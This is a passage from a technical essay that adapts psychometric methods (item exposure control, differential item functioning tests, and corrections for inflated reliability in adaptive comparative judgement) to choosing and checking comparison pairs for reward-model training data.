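Test designers use exposure control mainly to keep items secret. If an item appears in most tests, people who have taken the test can pass the answer on. Han considers exposure control unnecessary for some uses, such as personality measures and medical questionnaires. Secrecy hardly matters for reward data either, because a rater's preference has no correct answer to leak. Test designers also use exposure control to avoid wasting money on items that nobody sees, but an unused pair of AI responses costs little.

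Another reason does apply to reward data. *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)*, about a health questionnaire, warns that heavy reliance on a few items may be worrying even where security is not an issue. The designers' estimates of each item's discrimination contain errors, and a rule that picks the items with the highest estimates tends to pick ones whose discrimination was overestimated. Psychometricians call this capitalization on calibration error. It resembles the winner's curse, but the error is in the estimate of how informative the question is, and it affects every test that uses the item.

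Suppose two items both have a true discrimination of 1.3, but the designers estimate 1.55 for the first and 1.05 for the second. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so the first item appears more than twice as informative, and the rule will keep choosing it even though the second is equally good.

*Computerized Adaptive Testing: The Capitalization on Chance Problem* (Olea, Barrada and colleagues, 2012) used errors of about this size, which came from calibrating items on 500 simulated people. With a bank of 788 items, more than 90% of the items the adaptive test chose at some middling ability levels had overestimated discrimination, compared with about half under random selection. Estimates of the adaptive tests' information were about 30% too high across much of the ability range, which makes the standard error look 12% smaller than it is. Calibrating on 1,000 people reduced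 the overestimate of information to between 12% and 24%.

In the middle of the range, the ability estimates were not noticeably less accurate, so the main harm was overconfidence. But van der Linden and Glas (2000), whose findings Olea and colleagues summarise, found larger errors in some conditions with a very large bank, such as 1,200 items for a 20-item test. They also found that the items calibrated on the fewest people were used most. Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, conclude from earlier research that large calibration errors make ability estimates less accurate, especially at the extremes.

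Van der Linden and Glas found that capping item use with the Sympson–Hetter method only partly alleviated the problem. *a-Stratified Computerized Adaptive Testing in the Presence of Calibration Error* found that stratification was more robust than either the Sympson–Hetter method or random choice among the best few items. Stratification relies less on the error-prone estimates, whereas the other two methods start by ranking items by estimated information.

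### Estimation errors in a pool of comparison pairs

Choosing 5,000 pairs from a pool of a million leaves 200 candidates for each question asked, compared with 60 in van der Linden and Glas's example. With more candidates, selection is more likely to favor pairs whose uncertainty has been overestimated by chance. Suppose a developer measures uncertainty by the variance of predictions across an ensemble of five models, and the true variance is the same for every pair. If the predictions vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the 5,000 pairs with the highest estimated variance will all have estimates at least 3.7 times the true value. With an ensemble of 100 models, the factor is 1.4.

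Similar pairs share features, so the models will often overestimate how informative a whole cluster of pairs is. A selection rule could then fill much of a batch with pairs from that cluster. Refitting the models can correct some of these errors, which isn't possible in a test whose item parameters stay fixed. But refitting won't correct a wrong assumption built into the models, such as the assumption that raters understand every prompt equally well.

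Olea and colleagues describe a check used by Willse in 2002, who calibrated each item bank twice, then selected items with one set of estimates and calculated ability and information with the other. A reward model developer could similarly choose pairs with half of the ensemble and measure disagreement on those pairs with the other half. In the example of equally uncertain pairs, the second half's estimates would equal the true value on average, which would show that the first half's estimates were too high.

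### What to cap

Limiting how often an identical pair is repeated would achieve little, because many datasets ask raters about each pair only once. Deliberate repeats also help distinguish raters who disagree from raters who are indifferent. Limiting the number of comparisons drawn from each prompt does more, since 16 responses to a single prompt form 120 different pairs. A selection rule can also repeat the same contrast in style, such as bulleted lists against plain paragraphs, across thousands of prompts, or keep choosing from a cluster of similar prompts, such as forty versions of one tax question.

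*A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) describes two extensions of the Sympson–Hetter method that deal with similar cases. One also limits the use of material shared by several items, and the other limits how often particular items appear together. A reward developer could cluster the prompts by their features, separately cluster the pairs by the feature difference $z$, and limit how often each cluster is used.

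In an invented example, a selection rule allocates 100 questions among clusters of pairs and scores each cluster's pairs out of 10 for usefulness. A cap limits each cluster to 30 questions.

| Cluster | Score per question | Questions without cap | Questions with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 100 | 30 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total score | | 900 | 640 |

If the scores are right, the cap lowers the total by 29%. But if the prompts in cluster A are confusing and its questions are really worth only 3 points each, the true totals are 300 without the cap and 460 with it, so the cap raises the total by 53%.

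The cap also limits the effect of cluster A on the reward. Suppose the responses in every pair differ by one unit of frankness, and raters choose the franker one 55% of the time in cluster A and 80% of the time elsewhere. A single frankness weight fitted to all the answers would be 0.20 without the cap and 0.97 with it. If cluster A makes up 5% of the pool, a representative sample of pairs would give a weight of 1.31. The cap removes most of the distortion, but some remains because cluster A still supplies six times its share of the answers.

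The Sympson–Hetter method would be awkward to use here because its probabilities come from simulations with fixed item parameters, and a reward model changes after every batch. A running cap is simpler. *Customizable Bayesian adaptive testing with Python* gives a formula for the remaining quota,

$$f = \frac{r - n/N}{r}.$$

For reward data, $r$ would be the cap on a cluster's share of the answers, $n$ the number of answers from that cluster so far and $N$ the total number of answers so far. The developer would multiply each pair's score by its cluster's $f$. If cluster A has supplied 24 of the first 100 answers and the cap is 30%, $f$ is 0.2, and the score of a pair in A falls from 9 to 1.8.

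The progressive method would also suit reward data, because early reward models are the least reliable. It would give neglected pairs some chance of selection, which matters for correcting the reward later. PISA, an international assessment of school students, is a precedent that doesn't depend on keeping test questions secret. *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA* adopts the progressive method because uneven item use can cause problems with calibration and content coverage.

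The evidence for these exposure-control methods comes from research on adaptive testing, mostly simulations, so applying them to comparison pairs is an extrapolation. The closest methods tried on reward data are BAL-PM's prompt-diversity term and the one-question-per-prompt designs of Asghari and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues. Those experiments measured overall performance, so they don't show whether limiting reuse reduces distortion.

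### What to log

A developer should record the share of answers that comes from the most-used 1% of clusters. Even random selection will put this share above 1%. If 5,000 answers were spread at random over 1,000 equally large clusters, the ten most-used clusters would supply about 2.4% of the answers. A share of 20% would be a clear sign of concentration.

The share of the pool that is never queried is informative only when it is counted in clusters or prompts rather than pairs. If 5,000 different pairs are queried from a pool of a million, 99.5% of pairs go unqueried under any selection rule. Random selection would miss only about seven of the 1,000 clusters, however, so a rule that misses 300 leaves out much of the pool.

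Lim and Han also use a chi-square index, which summarises unevenness across the whole pool. Adapted to clusters, it is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_c \frac{(a_c - s_c)^2}{s_c},$$

where $a_c$ is cluster $c$'s share of the answers and $s_c$ is its share of the pool. If one of ten equal clusters supplies 55% of the answers and the others 5% each, the index is 2.25. Dividing the number of clusters by $1 + \chi^2$ gives about 3, so the collection is as concentrated as one spread evenly over three of the ten clusters.

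Test designers also track overlap, the average share of items that two examinees have in common. In Lim and Han's simulation, it was 34% when the program chose the most informative item and 21% under the method that used the pool most evenly. Low overlap helps keep test items secret, but a reward developer should have different rater groups answer some of the same pairs so that their answers can be compared.

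## Finding pairs that work differently across rater groups

When two groups of raters answer the same pair differently, they may want different things from an AI model, or one group may have misread a response. The reward should reflect differences in what people want, but not errors from misreading. Test designers have a similar problem when one group of students does worse on a maths item. The group may know less maths, or the item may be harder for them for a reason unrelated to maths, such as its wording.

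Designers separate these explanations by comparing students of equal ability. If equally able students from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly, the item has differential item functioning (DIF). Psychometricians use "impact" for a difference between the groups' results before students are matched on ability. In *DIF Detection and Description*, Dorans and Holland (1992) stress this distinction and the need to compare matched students.

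DIF can also occur in questions with no correct answer. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* gives the more general principle that people with the same level of a trait should have the same probability of any given response, whatever group they belong to. Chen Kaptur, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning (DIF) in Self-Reported Health Survey Data*, apply this principle to questions about people's own health. For a comparison pair, the trait could be how much a rater values frankness.

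Suppose that in both groups, raters who value frankness highly choose the franker response in a pair 80% of the time, and all other raters choose it 50% of the time. If 150 of the 200 raters in group A value frankness highly, but only 50 of the 200 in group B do, then 72.5% of group A and 57.5% of group B will choose the franker response. The pair has no DIF. The 15-point gap is impact because it comes from the raters' values, so the developer should keep it.

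### Two tests for DIF

In a hypothetical pair, two responses answer someone who asks what their scan results mean. The first says it is time to "get your affairs in order", a frank hint that the illness is fatal. The second is vaguer. Raters in group A grew up speaking English, and those in group B learned it later. All of them have judged the same set of other pairs, and the developer splits the raters into two strata by how often they chose the franker response in that set.

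| Stratum | Group A, first response | Group A, second response | Group B, first response | Group B, second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (chose frankness less often) | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Upper (chose frankness more often) | 80 | 20 | 65 | 35 |

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied to test items a method that Mantel and Haenszel had published in 1959 for research on disease. It combines the strata into a common odds ratio,

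$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k a_k d_k/n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k/n_k},$$

where $a_k$, $b_k$, $c_k$ and $d_k$ are the four counts in stratum $k$, from left to right, and $n_k$ is their total. Here it is $(18+14)/(8+6.5)$, or 2.21. The odds of choosing the first response are therefore about 2.2 times as high for a rater in group A as for a matched rater in group B. Without DIF, the ratio would be about 1.

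The Educational Testing Service (ETS) multiplies the natural logarithm of the ratio by −2.35 to convert it to its delta scale. The result for this pair is −1.86, and the minus sign means that group B chose the first response less often than matched raters in group A. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is equivalent to lowering the first response's score by $\ln 2.21$, or 0.79 points, for group B.

*A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) describes how ETS classifies these values. Category A contains items with an absolute value below 1.0 or a value not significantly different from zero. Category C, for the largest differences, contains items with an absolute value that is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0. Category B contains all other items. The limits of 1.0 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of about 1.5 and 1.9.

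The example barely qualifies for category C. The estimate of 1.86 has a standard error of 0.51, so it is 1.7 standard errors above 1.0, which is enough to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. With the same percentages but half as many raters, the pair would be in category B.

Logistic regression tests for DIF without needing strata. It predicts each rater's choice from a matching score $m$ and from group membership $g$, which is 1 for group A and 0 for group B:

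$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 m + \beta_2 g + \beta_3\, m g.$$

If $\beta_3$ is zero, the gap between matched raters is $\beta_2$ at every matching score, and any DIF is uniform. Otherwise, the gap changes with the matching score, and the DIF is non-uniform. To test for DIF, the developer fits the model with and without the last two terms and doubles the difference in log-likelihood. If there is no DIF, the result exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. In the example, it is 13.8. The DIF looks uniform because the odds ratios in the two strata are similar, at 2.25 and 2.15.

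The Mantel–Haenszel procedure can miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose the lower stratum stays the same, but in the upper stratum 65 raters in group A and 85 in group B choose the first response. Group A is then 20 points ahead in the lower stratum and 20 points behind in the upper one, and the common odds ratio is exactly 1. The regression test detects the difference, with a test statistic of 19.0.

Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 200 pairs at the 5% significance level and none of them has DIF, about ten will still be flagged by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, from the testing organisation ACT, warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, many of the flags could be false. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases.

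### Why adaptive tests are more exposed

An adaptive test uses fewer items, so each one has more influence on the result. If an item is 0.4 points harder for one group than its designers think, it lowers that group's ability estimates by about 0.01 points on a test of 40 equally informative items and about 0.02 on a test of 20.

The selection rule can also favour items that work better for one group. The ACT study found that highly discriminating items were more likely to favour White examinees, while less discriminating ones were more likely to favour minority examinees. These biases may partly cancel out in a fixed test that includes both kinds of item. An adaptive test could lose that balance, because a rule that maximises information selects highly discriminating items more often.

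On the other hand, an adaptive test can partly correct for unfair items. If an unfair item lowers an examinee's estimate, the program picks easier items, the examinee does better on them than the program predicts, and the estimate rises again. Erdem-Kara and Dogan (2022), in *The Effect of ratio of items indicating differential item functioning*, simulated adaptive tests in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the items were a full point harder for one group. With ten items, the root-mean-square error of the ability estimates stayed at about 0.27 in all three cases. In one kind of multistage test, which adapts only between blocks of items, the error rose from 0.38 to 0.45. But these figures are averages over all examinees and don't show the direction of the errors, so one group could still have received lower estimates.

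Piromsombat (2014), in *Differential item functioning in computerized adaptive testing*, found clearer limits to self-correction. In simulated 30-item tests, 6, 15 or 24 items had differential item functioning (DIF), at different stages of the test. The ability estimates recovered if the DIF came early, was moderate in size and affected a moderate number of items. In other cases, new items without DIF reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

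A reward model may have more trouble recovering from misreadings, because they can lead to more questions. In the scan example, 61% of all raters choose the first response, so the pair's entropy is 0.96 bits. If group B had answered like group A, 70% would have chosen that response and the entropy would be 0.88 bits. Uncertainty sampling is therefore more likely to select the pair when one group misreads it, and may then select other pairs with the same idiom.

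### Why adaptive selection hides DIF

In an ordinary test, designers can match examinees by the number of items they got right. In an adaptive test, stronger examinees receive harder items, so two people with very different abilities can both get about half their items right. The *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics* page in the manual for the software Winsteps describes matching people on estimated ability instead, which is possible even when they answered different items.

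Thayer, Wingersky and Zwick (1993), in *A Simulation Study of Methods for Assessing Differential Item Functioning*, tried a similar approach. Each simulated examinee answered 25 items from a pool of 75. The researchers used the answers to estimate how many of the 75 each examinee would have got right, and matched examinees on that number. They then tested the Mantel–Haenszel procedure and standardization, which averages the percentage-point gaps between matched groups. Results from both methods correlated highly with the true amounts of DIF and with the results of giving everyone all 75 items. However, estimating the number of correct answers relied on estimated parameters for every item in the pool, which a new pool of comparison pairs doesn't have.

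Matching on an adaptive score is less reliable when the items used to compute it have DIF. Piromsombat compared it with matching on the number of correct answers and on an ability estimate from a non-adaptive test. With moderate DIF, all three worked about equally well. With heavier contamination, matching on the adaptive score was worst at detecting DIF in new items, especially when the DIF was large and uniform. DIF in the matching items could also make uniform DIF in a new item look non-uniform.

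Adaptive selection also leaves fewer answers per item. *Detecting Biased Items Using CATSIB to Increase Fairness in Computer Adaptive Tests* (Chu and Lai, 2013) notes that common methods perform poorly when fewer than 200 people answer an item. In the paper's simulation of a multistage test, 7,000 examinees each answered 28 of 300 items, so each item received only about 250 to 275 answers per group. CATSIB, a method designed for adaptive tests, found 81% of the items with DIF. It wrongly flagged 5% of the others when the groups had equal average ability, but about 20% when the groups were 1.5 standard deviations apart. That is a serious problem for preference data, where a developer may be testing groups precisely because they have different values.

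*Accounting for CAT-Induced Dependency in Differential Item Functioning Detection* (2026) deals with another complication. In an adaptive test, an examinee's earlier answers determine when, and whether, they see an item, so the answers to that item are not independent. The paper groups people by the ability estimate they had just before seeing the item, in intervals of 0.1. For person $i$ in interval $j$, the model is

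$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 G_{ij} + \gamma_2 n_j + u_j + v_j G_{ij}.$$

$G_{ij}$ is 1 for members of the group that might be at a disadvantage and 0 for everyone else, and $n_j$ is the number of people in the interval. The random terms $u_j$ and $v_j$ let both the success rate and the gap between groups vary across intervals. The average gap, $\gamma_1$, measures uniform DIF.

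In simulated data without DIF, an ordinary logistic regression estimated a significant gap of 0.26 on one illustrative item, while the two-level model estimated a gap of 0.16 that was not significant. The two-level model's advantage was smaller in the larger simulations, where it wrongly flagged 3.9% to 4.5% of items on average, compared with 4.6% to 5.4% for the ordinary regressions. A test at the 5% level should wrongly flag about 5%, so the ordinary regressions were already close to the correct rate.

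Missed cases were a larger problem. When the researchers gave some items moderate DIF, the two-level model detected it less than half the time in 30 of 32 conditions, and the ordinary regressions did about as badly. These detection rates are rough because the models often failed to converge and each condition's rate came from 1 to 18 items. Still, even 5,000 simulated examinees were not enough for reliable detection, so a developer who tests adaptively collected pairs and finds no DIF shouldn't conclude that there is none.

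In preference collections, the dependence that the two-level model corrects for probably matters mainly when the developer tailors questions to individual raters.

### Seeding

The simplest way to get comparable data is seeding, or giving people some items regardless of what the adaptive rule would choose. Test designers use it to try out new items during live tests without counting them towards anyone's score. *Comparing Methods of Assessing Differential Item Functioning in a Computerized Adaptive Testing Environment* evaluates DIF tests for items seeded in this way. Thayer and colleagues also studied new items whose parameters were unknown. Their DIF estimates for these items correlated highly with the true values but tended to be slightly smaller than those for adaptively chosen items. With the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, the estimates also tended to be somewhat less precise.

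A developer needs to seed two sets of pairs. Every rater answers the first set, the matching pairs, which measure how much that rater values a quality such as frankness. The second set contains the pairs to be tested for DIF, and enough raters from each group must answer them. Both sets should appear at random points in a rater's session, since Erdem-Kara and Dogan note that item order can itself cause DIF.

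This takes too many answers for a small collection. The scan example used 400 answers to test one pair, so a budget of 5,000 would cover only 12 such pairs and leave almost nothing for adaptive selection. With 50,000 answers, the developer could ask 1,000 raters, half from each group, 50 questions each. If everyone answered ten matching pairs and four of the ten pairs under test, each tested pair would receive 400 answers. Seeding would use 14,000 answers, or 28% of the budget, but the developer could also use those answers to fit the reward. Pairs from a random reference sample can serve as seeds if enough raters from each group answer the same ones.

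Small groups need extra recruitment, because a group that makes up 2% of the raters would have only 20 members among the 1,000, far too few to test a single pair.

Testing types of pair takes fewer answers per pair than testing pairs individually. For example, the developer could combine all pairs in which one response uses an idiom. Ten answers are too few to detect DIF in one pair, but 40 similar pairs with ten answers each would provide 400. But averaging can hide a problem specific to one pair, or two problems that affect the groups in opposite directions.

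### What to match raters on

Comparison pairs have no correct answers to add up, so the developer has to choose another score for matching raters. The rater's weight on the value dimension that the pair tests, estimated from the matching pairs, is a better score than agreement with the pooled reward. Agreement would be a poor choice because it would give low scores both to careless raters and to raters with firm minority views.

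If a pair involves several value dimensions, the developer should match raters on all of them. Zieky describes a maths test with many algebra questions and few geometry questions. Total scores match people mainly on algebra, so a fair geometry question can appear to have DIF if the groups differ in geometry. Similarly, if one response in a pair mentions prayer and the developer matches raters only on frankness, the pair may show DIF because the groups differ in how much they value religious language, which is a real difference in values that the matching score left out.

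Some of the matching pairs may have DIF too. To handle this, ETS runs a preliminary analysis, removes items with high DIF values from the matching score, and then runs the analysis again. A reward developer can do the same, but this works only if most of the matching pairs are sound. If group B misreads most of them, the second analysis will still match the wrong people.

Matching raters on a score that contains errors can make a difference in values look like DIF. If the score has reliability $\rho$ and the groups' average weights differ by $D$, raters from different groups with the same score will still differ by about $(1-\rho)D$ on average. For example, if group A's average frankness weight is 2 points higher than group B's and the reliability is 0.7, matched raters differ by an average of 0.6 points. If a pair's responses differ by one unit of frankness, this creates a gap of about 1.4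 on the delta scale, close to the ETS limit of 1.5, even if everyone understands the pair perfectly.

CATSIB adjusts for this by moving each person's estimate towards the group average before matching. Chu and Lai's results suggest this correction is not enough when groups differ greatly. More matching pairs would help. If each of ten matching pairs provides 0.44 units of information about a rater's frankness weight, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.48. If the true weights within a group have a standard deviation of 1, the reliability is about 0.8. Matching on a second value dimension would require more pairs.

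Matching becomes impossible when groups barely overlap. In the earlier example of two groups with frankness weights of +2 and −2, no rater in one group had a counterpart in the other. In such cases a DIF test can't distinguish differences in values from misreadings, so the developer has to check directly whether people understood the responses.

### Values or understanding

A DIF test can flag a pair but doesn't show why it works differently across groups. Chu and Lai give an example from a Canadian maths exam in English and French. Students had to work out how long a film crew stayed if it arrived at 5:20 in the morning and left at 8:15 in the evening. The English version used A.M. and P.M., while the French version gave the second time as 20:15, which made the correct answer easier to see. Students taking the two versions had to understand different things before they could do the same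 calculation.

Even in a test, DIF doesn't prove that an item is unfair. Zieky describes a question about breast cancer that women find easier than men with the same overall score do. The question is fair in a licensing exam for nurses, who should all know the answer, but may be unfair in a test of general knowledge. Developers collect preference data to learn what people value, so a difference between groups may be what they are looking for.

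The developer could investigate by asking raters what the responses mean, such as which response in the scan example suggests that the patient may die. If 95% of group A but only 60% of group B identify the right one, misunderstanding is a likely cause. The developer could then test for DIF among only the raters who answered correctly. This comparison is imperfect because the members of group B who know the idiom may have lived longer in an English-speaking country, which may have changed their values.

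A randomised test of new wording gives stronger evidence. The developer replaces the idiom with a plain statement that the illness is probably fatal, then randomly assigns half of each group to the original pair and half to the new one. Suppose each version gets 400 answers, and the common odds ratio is 2.21 for the original and 1.1 for the new version. The gap between the groups has shrunk by 0.70 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of about 0.3, so the wording probably caused most of it. If the gap had stayed the same, the groups might really disagree, for example about whether a patient should hear such news from an AI model.

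If group B also rejects plainly worded bad news in other pairs, a difference in values becomes more likely. A gap that appears only when one response contains an unfamiliar idiom, brand name or date format suggests a difference in understanding.

The interface can produce similar gaps. If most of group B uses phones that show only the first few lines of each response, those raters may miss a warning at the end. The developer can check this by comparing phone and computer users within each group, or by assigning the two layouts at random.

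Some differences involve both values and understanding. A rater may understand a joke about illness and still find it offensive because of how people talk about illness where they live. Explaining the joke wouldn't change that rater's choice, so the developer should treat it as a preference. Although explaining the idiom might change a rater's choice, users like those in group B will also misunderstand it if the deployed model uses it. Group B's answers are therefore good evidence that this response serves them badly, but poor evidence that they dislike frankness. A reward with a frankness weight but no term for unclear wording would count the misunderstanding as a dislike of frankness. With the responses one unit of frankness apart, an estimate from this pair alone would put group B's frankness weight 0.79 too low.

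### What to do with a flagged pair

At ETS, people decide what happens to an item, using the statistic as a guide. If test designers find category C items after the test is taken but before scores are reported, reviewers who did not work on the test examine them, with outside reviewers as an additional safeguard. ETS removes any items that may be unfair before calculating the final scores. A reward developer should likewise include reviewers from the groups concerned, who are more likely to notice a confusing phrase.

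If raters misunderstood the pair, the best remedy is usually to reword it and ask both groups again. The developer should fit the frankness weight to the new answers and keep the old ones as evidence about the original wording. The developer should also check which later pairs the selection rule chose because of the misleading answers, since rewording one pair doesn't undo those choices.

If the pair can't be repaired, the developer can drop it along with both groups' answers, because removing only group B's would leave group A to decide the result alone. Replacing it with a pair on the same topic and value dimension would keep the collection balanced.

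If the groups understand the pair and still disagree, the developer should keep it and let the reward differ by group, for instance by fitting separate weights. ETS prefers items with little DIF when it assembles a test, but the same policy would be harmful when collecting preferences. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 pairs include religious language, and all 20 show DIF because the groups value it differently. Dropping them would remove every answer about religious language, and the remaining 980 pairs would make the groups look more alike than they are.

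## Checking and correcting a reward learned from adaptively chosen pairs

After dealing with flagged pairs, a developer still has to check whether the finished reward represents the intended raters and prompts. Measuring how well the reward agrees with the raters' choices in the data already collected may overstate how well it does so. Examiners who marked school work with adaptively chosen comparisons relied on a similar figure, and it was often much too high.

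### Inflated reliability in school assessment

In adaptive comparative judgement, judges mark essays or portfolios by picking the better of two at a time. A program fits a Bradley–Terry model with one score per piece, then pairs pieces whose current scores are close. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a 2009 trial in which 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios. The first round paired portfolios at random, and the next three paired those with equal numbers of wins. After that, the program looked for portfolios about 0.67 points apart, so that the better one should win two times in three. The judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs, and the reported reliability was 0.95.

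That figure is the scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences in quality:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{S^2 - \text{MSE}}{S^2}.$$

$S^2$ is the variance of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. In the trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, which gives 0.95.

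Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can raise estimated reliability above 0.8 even when the judgements are random. *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (2022) reports another of Bramley's findings, that a true reliability of 0.70 can appear as 0.95.

A defender of the method objected that the simulations were unrealistic, so Bramley and Vitello tested the method on real essays (described in Hamilton and Tawn, 2024, *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*). Eighteen examiners compared 150 English essays in adaptively chosen pairs, and 16 others compared the same essays in random pairs, with 13 or 14 comparisons per essay in each group. The first group also compared nearly every possible pair among 20 of the essays, which gave a standard for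 judging the adaptive scores.

*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports a reliability of 0.97 for the adaptive comparisons, but the comparisons among the 20 essays implied a true value of 0.82. The random pairs had a reliability of 0.70. (The last two figures became 0.84 and 0.72 in the final version.) Adaptive pairing may therefore have improved reliability, but by much less than the reported figure suggested. Even that gain is uncertain, because the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with an examiner's marks. The selection rule was a version of the progressive method, so a gradual start doesn't prevent the inflation.

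### Why early luck persists

Suppose all the essays are equally good and the judges choose at random. One essay wins its first few comparisons by luck and gets a score of 2, when the average is 0. With random pairing, its next opponents have an average score of about 0. The model predicts that it will win 88% of these comparisons, but it wins only half, so its score falls. With adaptive pairing, its next opponents also have scores of about 2, mostly because they were lucky too. The model now predicts that it will win half, which it does, so its score stays at 2.

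Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, give the same explanation, that adaptive pairing makes judges' later answers less likely to contradict the early ones. It also reduces the standard errors, because near-ties carry the most information under the model. After 11 near-tied comparisons, the standard error is about 0.6. If the essays are identical but luck has given their scores a standard deviation of 1.5, the formula gives a reliability of 0.84. With random pairs, the standard deviation would be close to the standard error, so the reliability would be close to zero.

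The real essays followed this pattern. Hamilton and Tawn report that the scores had a standard deviation of 4.65 with adaptive pairs, 1.77 with random pairs, and 1.52 with all the comparisons combined.

Ordinary adaptive tests mostly avoid this problem because their designers fix the difficulty of each item beforehand. Verhavert and colleagues propose a similar solution for essays, in which judges compare each new essay only with a reference set scored in an earlier, non-adaptive exercise. A new pool of AI responses has no such reference set.

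As with the market-research surveys, the same answers lead to the same estimates regardless of how the program chose the pairs. Hamilton and Tawn explain that adaptive pairing causes bias by making sets of answers that lead to extreme estimates more likely.

### How software makers and statisticians responded

The company that made the software ran its own check with the International Baccalaureate. Kimbell reports that two teams of judges ranked the same essays with a reliability of 0.95, but their rankings correlated at only 0.64. If the reliability had been accurate and both teams had applied the same standards, the correlation would have been about 0.95. In two studies of mathematics work, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, much closer to the reported reliability of about 0.9.

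Rangel-Smith and Lynch then investigated the problem for the software team. In their simulations, inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. They recommended pairing pieces of work 1.5 to 2.5 points apart instead of 0.67, with at least 15 rounds for a gap of 1.5 and 12 for a gap of 2.5. Wider gaps make each answer less informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer about a pair 1.5 points apart provides 60% as much information as one about an evenly matched pair, and at 2.5 points, it provides 28%. Bramley agreed that the changes would work but asked whether adaptivity was worth it.

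The program's current owner acknowledges in RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* that the concerns were real and led to changes. RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* cites a 2025 study of spoken language in which high reliability figures were consistent with conventional marks and with a comparison of results from two halves of the judgements. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its advice not to rely on a single figure is sound. Another provider, No More Marking, stopped developing its own adaptive method.

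Hamilton and Tawn tried to correct the scores themselves. Their bootstrap method

1. fits scores to the real answers;
2. treats those scores as true and simulates the whole collection many times with the same selection rule;
3. fits scores to each simulated collection and measures how far they are, on average, from the scores used to generate it;
4. subtracts that average error from the original scores.

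For example, if an essay's original score is 3.0 and its average score in the simulations is 3.8, the corrected score is 2.2. This correction almost eliminated the bias in tests with 100 simulated essays and 20 rounds. A simpler correction adds a small number of imaginary wins and losses between every two essays. It reduced the standard deviation for the real essays from 4.60 to between 1.43 and 1.91, depending on the strength of the correction.

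A reward developer could use the bootstrap if refitting the reward takes little compute. Simulating a 100-round collection 40 times would take 4,000 refits, which is feasible if the reward model is a few thousand weights on frozen features but not if it is a large language model. The simulations also assume that the Bradley–Terry model is right, so they can't correct distortion caused by misspecification.

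### Agreement on the chosen pairs

Reward models share weights across many pairs, so the effect of a lucky result probably persists less than it does when each essay has a separate score. Answers about other frank responses soon outweigh a lucky result for one frank response. But developers can make a similar mistake if they treat small standard errors, or agreement among the models in an ensemble, as evidence that a reward is accurate.

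A reward's agreement with the answers it was learned from is also unreliable evidence of its accuracy. Suppose 80% of the pairs in a pool are everyday requests and 20% are contested pairs, on which raters often disagree. A reward model predicts 80% of choices on everyday pairs and 55% on contested ones, so its accuracy across the pool is 75%. If the selection rule spends 75% of its questions on contested pairs, accuracy on the chosen pairs is only about 61%. A rule that favours clear-cut pairs would instead make the model look more accurate than it is. *Active Testing* (2021) found that, without a correction, testing image classifiers on adaptively chosen images clearly overestimated their error rate.

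Changes in this accuracy over time are just as hard to interpret, because the rule picks different pairs in each round. If accuracy rises from 61% to 66%, the reward may have improved or the later pairs may have been easier.

*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) notes that scale separation reliability can also be too high when raters judge by different standards. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that this reliability figure is a reasonable substitute for a measure of agreement between raters, but recommended a threshold of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. Even a correct figure for agreement among the raters who took part provides no information about people who didn't.

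### A random reference sample

The most dependable check is a random reference sample. The developer draws pairs at random from the pool, regardless of which ones the selection rule would choose, and has randomly chosen raters from each group compare them. The developer should not use these answers to fit the reward or select later questions. Gathering them throughout data collection prevents a change in the interface or instructions from affecting only the random sample or only the adaptively chosen pairs. If the language model generates new responses as it trains, the pool changes, and the final check needs a fresh sample.

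The required size depends on the margin of error. For an accuracy of $a$ and a 95% margin of $m$, the number of answers is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{m^2}.$$

The table assumes an accuracy of 70% and three rater groups, and compares the total with a budget of 5,000 answers.

| Margin of error | Answers per group | Answers for three groups | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 81 | 243 | 5% |
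| ±5 points | 323 | 969 | 19% |
| ±3 points | 897 | 2,691 | 54% |

The developer should recruit raters from each group separately. If a group makes up 2% of raters, an ordinary random sample would need about 16,000 answers to include 323 from that group. To calculate overall accuracy, the developer can weight each group's result by its share of the target population.

These figures also assume that every answer is independent. If each rater gives ten answers, and the reward's correctness on one of them has a correlation of 0.05 with its correctness on another, the sample has to be 45% larger, or about 468 answers instead of 323.

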